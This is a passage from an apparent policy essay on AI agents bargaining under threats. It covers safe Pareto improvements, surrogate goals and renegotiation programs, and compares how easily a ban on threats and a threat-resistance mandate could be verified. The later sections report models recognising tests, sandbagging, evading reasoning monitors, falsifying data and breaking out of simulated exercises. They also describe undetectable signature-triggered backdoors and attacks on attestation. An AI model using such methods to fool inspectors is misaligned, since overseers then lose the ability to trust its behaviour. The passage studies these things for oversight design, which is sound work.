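| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second driver concedes, first pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second driver concedes, first pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second driver concedes, first pays 4 |

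Neither driver does worse in any row, and both incentives halve, so their ratio stays the same. The advantage of swerving against a driver who dares falls from 10 to 5, and the advantage of daring against a driver who swerves falls from 2 to 1. In the equilibrium where neither driver knows what the other will do, each still dares one time in six, and each driver's expected payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

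The drivers sometimes crash on purpose, even though they could share 8, because the agreement has to leave some harm in place to keep daring as risky, relative to the other outcomes, as it was before. If they instead split the 8 equally whenever both wrote Dare, each would do better by writing Dare whatever the other wrote, so both would always write it and get 4. A driver who would have won 5 in the original game would then lose by joining. For the same reason, Alice burns 2 in the running example when Bob's agent refuses a surrogate threat.

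Instead of crashing, the drivers can both swerve and each burn 5, which also leaves them at −2, if they can commit to burning money or anything else they value. Burning can also make an SPI possible where there was none. Sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff raises the other's by too much to keep the structure of the game, and the other player can then burn the excess. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where token games without burning offer no improvement, burning can make only one of the players better off.

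Payments between the players can do more, and they don't require a dominated option like Concede. If the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for winning, a token game with payments can change each of that driver's payoffs v to 0.8v + 1.2 while leaving the second driver's unchanged. The first driver's payoff from a crash is then −6 instead of −9.

In the original symmetric game without Concede, payments alone achieve nothing, because every outcome except the crash is already worth the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The drivers commit to always playing an outcome worth 6 in total and to paying the holder of a security the difference between 6 and the total their written choices would have produced. If both write Dare, they pay 24, because a crash would have been worth −18. This leaves them at −9 each, as if they had crashed. A buyer who thinks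 each driver writes Dare one time in six expects the security to pay 24 × 1/36, or two thirds, and will pay up to that amount for it. The drivers split the price.

This is insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay the buyer if they fail to coordinate. Such a contract can improve almost any game whose outcomes differ in total value. But the buyer profits when the drivers fail, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the buyer can't influence the game. An enforcer that allowed these contracts between powerful agents would need to ensure that this assumption holds.

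### How often the parties can find one

To compare these commitment abilities, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then checked whether each game had each kind of SPI, except the outside-buyer scheme, for which they already had strong theoretical results.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Games with strict SPIs for both players |
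|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One fixed plan, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Representatives with made-up payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Representatives with made-up payoffs, and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments are far ahead in the first column, but most of their lead comes from games in which only one player can gain, which make up 33% of all the games. The other player neither gains nor loses by agreeing, and might hold out for a reward. Where both players can gain, the advantage over the older method with payments is only about one percentage point.

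Agents that rule out more actions also have more SPIs to choose from. If they also drop actions that a random mixture of other actions would beat, the figure for token games with payments rises to 51.6%. None of these percentages is an estimate for real disputes, because the target of extortion usually stands to lose much more than the threatener, and random payoffs rarely produce that pattern. The experiment is better evidence about which commitment abilities are worth having.

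### Programs that renegotiate

Token games require the players to make a joint commitment before they play. DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that choose their programs separately but can read each other's code. Their renegotiation program is a wrapper around whatever program the agent would have used anyway, which they call its default. It works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs the default.
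2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. Each program then applies its own rule for improving on that result. If both rules give the same answer, the programs carry it out. Otherwise the default result stands.

In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each assistant thinks the other will probably insist on its favourite slot but give way to an assistant that never yields. Each assistant's best response is then never to yield, so one insists on slot 1, the other insists on slot 2, and the meeting doesn't happen. With renegotiation, they could agree to treat any clash as a vote for slot 3.

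DiGiovanni's research agenda gives a grimmer example, in which two agents negotiate over the values of their successor. One demands an equal share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, the agents would still make these incompatible demands, but both would then try to take over by force without using the device. This would be an improvement for both, and they wouldn't have to agree on what would be fair.

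An agent has reason to adopt the wrapper because it seems to offer a possible gain without making the agent worse off. If its counterpart doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the agent does what its default would have done. If the proposals match, it does at least as well as it would have under the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every agent is therefore willing to use some renegotiation program, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so, meaning that whenever no renegotiation takes place, they treat the wrapped program exactly as they would treat its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that others would have little reason to punish it, because in those cases the wrapped program treats them no differently than the default would.

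That argument works best if agents read each other's code closely. DiGiovanni points out in the agenda that an agent afraid of being exploited might avoid detailed information about its counterpart and base its demands on something cruder, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. It could then bargain harder against anyone who does. The proofs also assume that agents choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says the work needs more checking.

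Both rules must give the same answer, but if several improvements are available, each side may insist on the one it likes best, and the bargaining problem starts again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. Each agent can safely include fallback outcomes that give the other side no more than the least it could get in any efficient outcome, unless its default result was already better. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the meeting example, the efficient choices are slots 1 and 2, and the least that either principal gets from them is 1. Both assistants can therefore accept slot 3. Neither gains by holding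 out for this fallback, because giving in completely would have been just as good for its principal.

Each set has to depend on the other side's program, because an agent that offered the fallback to everyone might end up with it when a better deal was available. Even with this refinement, agents are guaranteed no more than the fallback, and the paper shows that they may fail to agree on anything better. DiGiovanni's agenda also reports a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback to any counterpart that renegotiates in this way, including one that has raised its demands because it now has little to lose. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally.

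In the running example, suppose the only question is whether Bob pays Alice 10. The worst efficient outcome for Bob is to pay, and the worst for Alice is to get nothing. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice would have carried out the threat, the fallback means that Bob loses 10 instead of 100 and Alice loses nothing instead of 2. If the agent still concedes six times in ten, Bob's expected loss falls from 46 to 10. But Alice's expected gain rises from 5.2 to 6, because she no longer loses anything when the agent refuses. The break-even concession rate falls to zero, so Bob's agent can no longer make threats unprofitable by refusing most of them. A surrogate goal lowers only T, while this kind of SPI also lowers C, which deterrence by refusal depends on.

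### The caravan and the bandits

Vojta Kovařík raised the main objection to safe Pareto improvements in 2021. The theory treats each side's way of bargaining as fixed, but agents that know conflict has become less harmful have a reason to bargain differently.

In Kovařík's example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan carrying goods worth 10. Each side needs to spend 1 on food. If the caravan gives in to an armed ambush, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the rest, leaving each with 3 after food. If it resists, the goods are destroyed and people on both sides get hurt, leaving each side with −2. The proposed SPI is that the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as it would have if they were armed.

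| Caravan's payoff, bandits' payoff | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant tells the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant tells the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

For any fixed instruction, both sides do better in the right-hand column, so the agreement is an SPI. But the merchant chooses the instruction, and against unarmed bandits he gets 9 from resisting and only 4 from giving in. If he expects the bandits to honour the agreement, he will therefore tell the caravan to resist. The bandits will still go unarmed, because against a caravan that resists they get −1 unarmed and −2 armed. The only equilibrium therefore leaves them with −1, down from the 3 they got before the SPI was available.

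An SPI that weakens extortion can also weaken someone with a fair claim to payment, if that person gets paid because conflict would be harmful. If the bandits could earn 1 by farming, they would give up robbery and the merchant would keep the full 9, which seems like a success for the SPI. Kovařík then replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and charge caravans for it. The payoffs in the table are the same, but if the rangers leave, any caravan that sets out does worse than one that stays at home. The merchant refuses to pay, the rangers take up farming, and trade stops. Both had 3 under the old arrangement, but now the merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1.

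This can happen without anyone planning it. If many merchants and gangs meet at random and the more profitable strategies spread, unarmed gangs replace armed ones, then caravans that resist replace those that give in, and finally the gangs disband. Principals might also gradually choose more aggressive representatives without noticing that the SPI is the reason.

Kovařík concludes that whether SPIs work depends on the setting. If the same two sides meet repeatedly, the bandits can keep the caravan paying by threatening to bring their weapons next time. If the merchant can see whether the bandits are armed before giving instructions, the bandits do best to refuse the SPI, because they get 3 if they come armed and −1 if they come unarmed.

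Oesterheld replied that supporters of SPIs already knew about this condition, and that agents could often meet it. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld accepts that it would be a problem if someone spent twenty years training AI systems differently because a surrogate goal was coming anyway. The problem is smaller in an isolated negotiation, or for an agent that changes its own goals immediately, since the new goals guide everything it does afterwards. Oesterheld imagines two people who each send a lawyer and sign a contract to pay the lawyers according to how well they do in the modified game. Both lawyers may know that the threats are harmless. If a client begs one of them never to give in, the lawyer still earns more by ignoring the plea.

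A client could get around the contract by hiring a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld doubted that people could easily tell which lawyers are more aggressive, while Kovařík suspected that people are better at this than they realise. Kovařík's worry seems more serious for AI agents. A developer can run thousands of simulated negotiations and keep whichever version gains the most, which can defeat the purpose of the agent's promise even if the agent keeps it.

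In the original theory, an SPI improves on the parties' default way of playing, but Oesterheld has also pointed out that the theory doesn't explain why they should compare it only with that default. For example, once a surrogate goal has made Alice's threats harmless, Bob would do even better with an agent that refused them all. Alice can foresee this, so she has less reason to cooperate.

One response is to look for changes that improve on any strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for this with renegotiation programs, which can be added to an aggressive default strategy as easily as to a mild one. Another response is to have the agent adopt its surrogate goal before it chooses its bargaining commitments. The agent then minds if someone carries out a surrogate threat, so it has no reason to refuse more often than before. Bob would have a reason to refuse more often if he set the policy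 first, because he would know that surrogate threats can't hurt him.

### Keeping demands where they were

The bandits need to know that the SPI won't make the caravan resist more often. A promise to treat armed and unarmed demands alike doesn't guarantee this, because the merchant can keep that promise by resisting both. DiGiovanni describes two ways to make this requirement precise.

Participation independence means that an agent's demands are the same as they would have been if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that they are the same as if the agent had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the other side would stay out. It satisfies the first condition and violates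 the second. (DiGiovanni calls both definitions provisional.)

The argument for participation independence is that if refusing to take part wouldn't lower the other side's demands, a counterpart doesn't weaken its position any further by joining. But the merchant in Kovařík's example already satisfies this condition, because the instruction to resist is fixed before the bandits arrive and is the same whether or not they bring weapons. So the bandits join, and they still end up far worse off than if nobody had invented the SPI. The merchant violates foreknowledge independence, because a merchant who knew that the bandits would be armed would have told the caravan to give in. If the merchant had to keep to that instruction, both sides would get 4.

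DiGiovanni is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, but reports that some researchers consider it important. One attraction is that it protects agents from conflict with outsiders. Suppose a fifth of the gangs ignore the agreement and stay armed, and merchants must choose one instruction for all encounters. Resisting is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 on average, and giving in is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. Merchants therefore choose to resist, and one ambush in five ends in a real fight that they would have avoided if they had expected every gang to be armed. They prefer to resist until half the gangs are armed. An SPI that raises demands can therefore cause real violence between those who use it and those who don't.

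### What compulsion would change

Most work on SPIs is about when agents would adopt them voluntarily. An enforcer could instead require them, for example by licensing only agents that accept a token game or carry a renegotiation program. Agents under the enforcer's authority then wouldn't have to worry about being the only one to join. They also couldn't turn down a good SPI to appear tough and get a better offer next time. Kovařík considers such refusals quite likely when agents meet repeatedly and don't know each other's payoffs. Compulsion might help most in games where only one side can gain, which made up a third of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, because the other side could no longer hold out for a share.

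Making the SPI compulsory wouldn't stop agents from entering it with higher demands, and could make this worse. A merchant who knows that the law forces every gang to come unarmed can resist with complete confidence. In a voluntary arrangement, the bandits could respond by taking up their weapons again, and this possibility keeps the caravan paying when the two sides meet repeatedly. Bandits who obey a mandate can't respond this way.

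Against real bandits, an enforcer might welcome this. The target can refuse without risk, extortion earns nothing, and nobody suffers the losses that a refusal design can cause when deterrence fails. But the rangers also lose their leverage. To protect them, the enforcer would have to provide another way to collect a fair debt, such as a court, which would have to decide who is owed what. A ban on threats faces the same baseline problem. Requiring foreknowledge independence instead would preserve both the rangers' and the bandits' income, and the enforcer would need evidence of what each agent would have demanded had it expected no SPI.

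A more practical rule might require developers to install a surrogate goal before an agent makes any bargaining commitments, and to leave those commitments to the agent. This would use Oesterheld's ordering of decisions to limit demands. It would work less well for token games and renegotiation programs, which leave the agents' goals unchanged, so an agent still knows that the conflict has become less harmful.

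The enforcer would also have to deal with disputes over which SPI to use. In another of Kovařík's examples, two friends go out together, and each wants to be the cool one while the other plays a supporting role. If both insist, neither gets anything. An SPI could replace that clash with a lottery to decide who gives way, but the friends would then have to settle the odds, and any odds are equally stable once both expect them. A law that only required them to agree on some lottery would leave them bargaining over almost the same thing as before.

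Such disputes are more common when agents can pay each other. Among Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games where both players could gain, the players had different favourite SPIs in about 39% of cases with plain token games and 63% with payments. The figure was only about 3% when representatives played for made-up payoffs without payments. These figures assume that both players know what every SPI is worth to each of them, but in practice an SPI's value depends on private beliefs about how the original game would have gone.

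The enforcer could choose one SPI for everybody, but its choice would decide who got most of the benefit. The enforcer would interfere less if it only required agents to accept the fallback that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe and let them negotiate something better. Oesterheld points out that where the original conflict would have been terrible, any SPI with no room for further improvement removes most of the damage, leaving the parties much less to argue over. Still, the running example suggests a limit to this minimal rule. It would cap Bob's loss at 10 per threat, but Alice would lose nothing when he refused, so she could threaten him as often as she liked.

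An SPI may harm people outside the bargain, because the definition counts only the parties to it. Two companies that would otherwise cut prices to win each other's customers could both gain by agreeing to simulate the price war and divide the market according to the result. Their customers would pay more, and in most countries the agreement would break competition law. A rule requiring agents to replace costly conflict would therefore need to exempt conflicts that benefit others, and agents would have a reason to present cartels as agreements to avoid conflict.

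## Which rule is easier to verify

To enforce a ban on threats, an inspector has to prove that someone made a threat, for example that Alice threatened on a certain day to harm Bob if his agent didn't pay. Enforcing a requirement that agents be designed to resist threats means establishing how Bob's agent would respond to demands that nobody has made yet. Courts have centuries of practice in proving acts. Predicting how an AI system will behave in a situation it has never encountered is a much newer skill, and some of the methods for this became less reliable during 2026.

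### A threat always has a witness

A threat only works if it reaches its target, so every threat has at least one witness, whereas a factory can dump waste at night without anyone noticing. Alice may also have to prove that she is serious. Suppose she shows Bob's agent the auditable instructions of a subagent that will burn down his warehouse unless he pays. Bob's agent then has evidence that would also convince an enforcer. Better commitment tools can therefore make threats easier to prosecute, even though they also make them more dangerous.

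Alice has ways around this. Cryptographers have designed proofs that convince only one chosen recipient, because anyone else knows the recipient could have forged them. Bob's agent would know that Alice had bound herself, but couldn't prove it to anyone else. Alice could also hint vaguely at the threat, which would leave little to prosecute but be less likely to frighten anyone into paying.

The witness may also keep quiet. If only 2% of the targets who pay report the threat, someone who makes a single threat will almost certainly escape, while someone who makes 35 has about an even chance of being reported at least once. So a ban tends to produce better evidence against serial extortionists than against someone who makes one enormous demand.

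Some reports will be false, since Bob could forge a threat to get a rival punished, so the enforcer needs to know which agent really sent a message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents as a priority.

Experience with monitoring AI models suggests that acts are easier to catch than dispositions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, says that a monitor that sees only a model's actions could probably flag many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. But the monitor would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance on a test from a lack of ability. Similarly, an explicit threat is easier to spot than an agent's tendency to concede slightly more often than the law allows.

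### Every version needs its own certificate

The enforcer of a ban on threats can ignore agents that never threaten anyone, but the enforcer of a mandate to resist threats has to certify every agent, because one that would give in shows no sign of it until someone exploits it.

AI agents are easier to vet than people in one respect. A million copies of an agent can share exactly the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so one set of tests can cover them all. But those copies can still behave differently if their owners give them different instructions, memories or tools.

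A certificate would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its successor less than eleven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on that card, reports that the new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. An inspector who had certified the old model's candour would have had to test the new one from scratch.

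### The agent has to recognise a threat

Under a mandate, Bob's agent has to decide whether Alice made a threat or an offer before it can refuse a threat or redirect it. The baseline problem therefore remains, even though no court has to rule on it.

The inspector also needs a definition of a threat to mark the test. An agent that rejected every proposal would get a perfect score on a test containing only threats, so the test must also include honest offers. Someone then has to classify boycotts and requests for protection money as threats or honest offers.

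Unlike a court, the agent has to decide at once, using whatever Alice chooses to show it. She can also rehearse her wording on a copy of the agent. Even plain wording can cause errors. Oesterheld and colleagues noticed that some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it, and so gave in to threats that should not have affected them. The researchers fixed this by clarifying their instructions. They also included scenarios in which "threat" had another meaning, such as a bush fire threatening a house with money inside. An inspector would need many such tricky cases and would have to keep them secret from developers.

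### How many trials a certificate takes

Suppose the inspector threatens an agent n times in separate trials and it never concedes. If the agent's true concession rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the inspector needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small rates, n is roughly 3/p. The required rate falls as Alice's demand rises. The table assumes that carrying out a threat reduces Alice's payoff by 2, as in the running example, and that Bob has enough at stake for her to make the larger demands.

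| Alice's demand | Concession rate at which she breaks even | Trials needed without a concession |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 6 | 17 |
| 48 | 1 in 25 | 74 |
| 198 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1,998 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Seventeen trials are far too few when the stakes are high. An agent that concedes 1% of the time has an 84% chance of conceding in none of them. If Alice demands 1,998 from this agent, she expects to gain 0.01 × 1,998 − 0.99 × 2 = 18 from each threat. With the original demand of 10, she would expect to lose money.

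A short test can also fail an agent that complies. The refusal design in the running example concedes one time in ten, which is rarely enough to deter Alice from demanding 10. But it would have only about a 17% chance of getting through 17 trials without conceding. A fairer test would use 180 trials and pass any agent that conceded no more than 21 times. An agent that concedes one time in six, which is the limit, would fail about 96% of the time, and an agent that concedes one time in ten would pass about 81% of the time.

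Running 2,995 trials on software shouldn't be expensive. OpenAI, for example, replayed more than 54,000 past tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model. It is harder to make sure that the trials resemble the threats the agent will face.

### What a clean record covers

The arithmetic applies only to situations like those in the test, and small changes in wording can make a situation different. In one example OpenAI published, the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. An inspector who had seen only those 20,000 runs could have certified a falsification rate below about one in 6,700, but the rate without the explanation was about eleven times that limit.

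The UK's AI Security Institute put the same model through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. Neither experiment involved extortion, but whether an agent gives in to a threat could depend just as heavily on a sentence in its instructions that the inspector didn't think to vary.

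Alice can also search for a threat that works, whereas the inspector measures an average over many threats. If one phrasing in a thousand makes Bob's agent give in every time and the others never do, the inspector will measure a concession rate of one in a thousand. Once Alice finds that phrasing, she can make the certified agent give in whenever she likes.

A better test would therefore let an attacker try repeatedly and pass the agent only if it resisted every attempt. OpenAI already reports results this way for one set of attempts to talk its models out of their safety rules. This standard is hard to meet. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside material. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 330 tries, and an agent that negotiates with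 strangers all day could face that many in an afternoon.

### Agents that recognise a test

All this assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real life. If it can tell them apart, more trials don't help, because an agent that refuses every threat it recognises as a test will pass 2,995 trials as easily as 17.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra said so in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6% when it was set to reason for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.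 The *Singapore Consensus* describes such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the rate rose to roughly 8% after researchers found and suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising an evaluation. This is encouraging for inspectors who can see inside a model, but the method only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate may have been higher.

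An inspector could instead try to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took real conversations from its staff's coding work and had a new model write the next step. Only 9.6% of these runs contained signs that the model suspected a test. Another model, asked to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones, chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An inspector could replay an agent's real negotiations in the same way and insert a threat. Coding work supplies thousands of real examples a day, but real threats against agents are rare, so the inserted threat might be the only part that looked artificial.

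Reading an agent's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on a test, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". Conceding to a threat should be at least as easy to hide, since it takes very little reasoning.

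Even thorough training in resisting threats may not reduce the need for testing. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on blackmail tests didn't carry over to unfamiliar situations. An agent trained to refuse ransom demands over stolen files might still pay when someone threatens a supplier.

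### Hidden objectives and backdoors

An inspector can also look for the cause of bad behaviour before seeing an example of it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly.

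These results suggest that an enforcer should insist on access to weights and training data. But the researchers planted both flaws themselves, and the teams knew something was wrong with the model. An inspector checking Bob's agent has a harder task, because an agent that secretly pays ransoms may have an ordinary objective, such as saving Bob 90.

A dishonest developer could hide a flaw much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can add a secret trigger to a model that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, produces whatever output the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves normally, so a tester would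 have to forge a signature to see any difference.

An agent designed to refuse threats could therefore refuse in every one of a billion trials and still concede to anyone who had bought the key from its developer. The proof covers only inspectors who can query the model but can't read its code, since anyone who read the code would find the signature check. For certain simpler kinds of model, though, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. Nobody has proved the same for large language models. Still, a clean audit doesn't prove that a deceptive developer hasn't hidden a backdoor, so an enforcer would do better to supervise the training itself.

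This is less of a problem for a ban. A backdoor could make an agent issue threats, but each threat would still have to reach a target.

### Is the certified agent the one in use?

Even a perfect audit covers only the agent the developer submitted. Bob might submit one agent for certification and negotiate with another, or use the certified agent but privately tell it to pay whenever the harm exceeds 50.

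Attestation checks whether the agent that is running is the one the inspector approved. The inspector computes a short digital fingerprint of the approved weights, instructions and surrounding program. Later, a chip that supports attestation measures what it has loaded and signs the result, which Alice or the enforcer can compare with the approved fingerprint. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints won't match. Another option is to record the agent's answers and rerun a random sample on an approved copy.

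Attestation is less reliable if Bob owns the chip. In 2025 a group including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to current server chips could extract the signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000, in an attack they called TEE.fail. With those keys, Bob could sign a false statement about what was running. Attestation is therefore more trustworthy when the agent runs in a data centre that neither Bob nor the agent's developer controls.

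Attestation also can't show that the attested agent makes the final decision. Bob could let that agent refuse and then send Alice the money himself. An agent that keeps learning from experience stops matching its fingerprint, so the enforcer would have to forbid such learning or keep certifying the updated agent.

The inspection methods that governments might accept from a rival are much cruder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for the United States and China on the assumption that neither trusts the other. The treaty relies on locating AI chips, monitoring how they are used, interviewing researchers and hearing from whistleblowers. None of these methods requires predicting how a model would respond to something new, and the paper describes the inner workings of current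 models as "effectively opaque". Counting chips would do little to enforce a ban on threats, because sending a threat takes hardly any computing power. But if an enforcer already monitored the chips for another reason, it could also check which agents were running on them.

### What an inspector would check in each design

A refusal design is the simplest to test because the inspector only has to check that the agent's rate of concession stays below a limit. The inspector needs more trials as the stakes rise, but every trial has a clear result, and an agent that refuses too often still deters threats. If the rule demanded complete refusal, one concession would prove a breach.

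A surrogate goal requires an agent to concede to surrogate threats at the same rate as to default threats. If Bob's agent concedes to default threats 60% of the time, the inspector needs about 2,050 trials of each kind to measure the gap between the two rates to within three percentage points, and more than 18,000 of each to measure it to within one. The 20 answers per scenario that Oesterheld and colleagues collected leave a margin of error of about 30 points in any one scenario. An agent could also have the right overall rate while conceding too readily over money and too rarely over reputation, and Alice would then choose the kind of threat that suited her.

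With a cost ratio of 2, Alice tolerates an error between three and four points, so the 2,050 trials of each kind give just about enough precision.

The three-step scaffolding that worked well in the 2026 experiment is easier to inspect than a surrogate goal trained into a model. An inspector can read the program and confirm that the part of the agent that decides whether to concede is never told that the threat was harmless. The inspector must still test whether the agent detects surrogate threats and rewrites them correctly, but both are narrow tasks whose results a person can check. This works only if the rewritten threat contains no clue to its origin. A model that had seen thousands of oddly uniform rewrites might learn to recognise them.

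Safe Pareto improvements can require an even harder check. In the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, each side must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different counterpart. Otherwise, Alice may worry that Bob's program bargains harder because she has agreed to renegotiate. If the program is short and readable, the inspector can check that it calls the same default strategy whether or not the other side agrees to renegotiate. If that default is a language model, the inspector must also check that the model receives no information about whether the other side has agreed.

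An inspector can't tell from an agent's program whether its demands are what they would have been had it expected no SPI, because that depends on choices Bob made before the agent existed. The inspector could ask the developer to build a second agent for a world without SPIs and compare the two, but the developer would know why and could make the second agent just as aggressive. Dated records of each stage of development would be better evidence, if the enforcer had required them from the start.

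Bob could give his AI a surrogate goal and hand all further decisions to it. DiGiovanni asks whether others would then only need to verify the change in the AI's goal, and not how it would have bargained in other circumstances. This is still an open research question. Even if the answer is yes, an inspector would have to confirm what goal a neural network has, which is what audits for hidden objectives try to do.

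### Who wants the inspector to succeed

Threateners have strong reasons to hide from the enforcer. The enforcer can still enforce a ban because it needs only the target's cooperation, not the threatener's, and the target may want the threatener punished.

Under a mandate, Bob has a reason to welcome inspection, since his agent deters threateners only if they believe in its design. But he may want them to believe something false. With a refusal design, he would like Alice to think that his agent never pays, but if she threatens him anyway, he would rather pay 10 than lose 100. With a surrogate goal, he would like her to think that his agent minds when she burns money, but have it refuse her demands. An inspector therefore has to look for secret concessions in a refusal design and secret refusals in a surrogate goal design.

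Alice may not expose a false certificate. If she discovers that Bob's supposedly unyielding agent pays, she has found a source of income and won't want to share it. Bob won't report the payment either, because he broke the law by making it. A secret payment under a mandate can therefore leave both of them wanting to stay silent, whereas under a ban Bob might report it. A false surrogate goal is more likely to come to light, because Alice loses money when the agent refuses her and has no reason to protect Bob. But she can complain to the enforcer only if making surrogate threats is legal.

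Openness can also harm honest targets. If Bob publishes his agent's weights to prove that it resists threats, Alice can use them to search for wording that makes it give in. He might prefer to show them only to the enforcer, but that makes the inspection more intrusive and requires Alice to trust the enforcer's findings. Inspectors may also need AI systems to run and mark so many trials. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that when AI oversees AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight.

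### Verdicts

The ban is easier to verify when someone carries out a threat or the target reports it, because the enforcer then has damage or a message to investigate. Tracing the sender is a familiar problem, though sometimes a difficult one. If the target pays quietly, the enforcer may never hear of the threat, and testing agents in advance could reveal more about how often targets pay than waiting for reports would. Neither rule is easier to verify for veiled hints and lawful acts used as leverage, because the inspector has to decide what counts as a threat in both cases.

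The designs differ among themselves by more than the phrase "design mandate" suggests.

| Design | What an inspector could reasonably certify in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refusal, ordinary stakes | A low concession rate for familiar kinds of threat, from a cooperative developer |
| Refusal, very high stakes | Very little, because a rare exception or a recognised test could be decisive |
| Surrogate goal in a separate program | That the decision step can't see the substitution, and that detection and rewriting usually work |
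| Surrogate goal trained into a model | A rough match between the two concession rates in tested situations |
| Renegotiation program | That the program treats its default strategy as promised, if the code is readable |
| Demands unaffected by the expectation of an SPI | Almost nothing without records from the agent's development |

If an enforcer had to choose one mandate based only on verification, refusal would be best for everyday extortion, and a surrogate goal in a separate program would be more sensible where a failure would be catastrophic. An undetected error in a refusal design can invite a threat against everything Bob values. But if the surrogate program misses a surrogate threat and the agent refuses it, Alice burns her own money and Bob loses nothing, although she may threaten his property next time.

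## Which rule leaves more freedom

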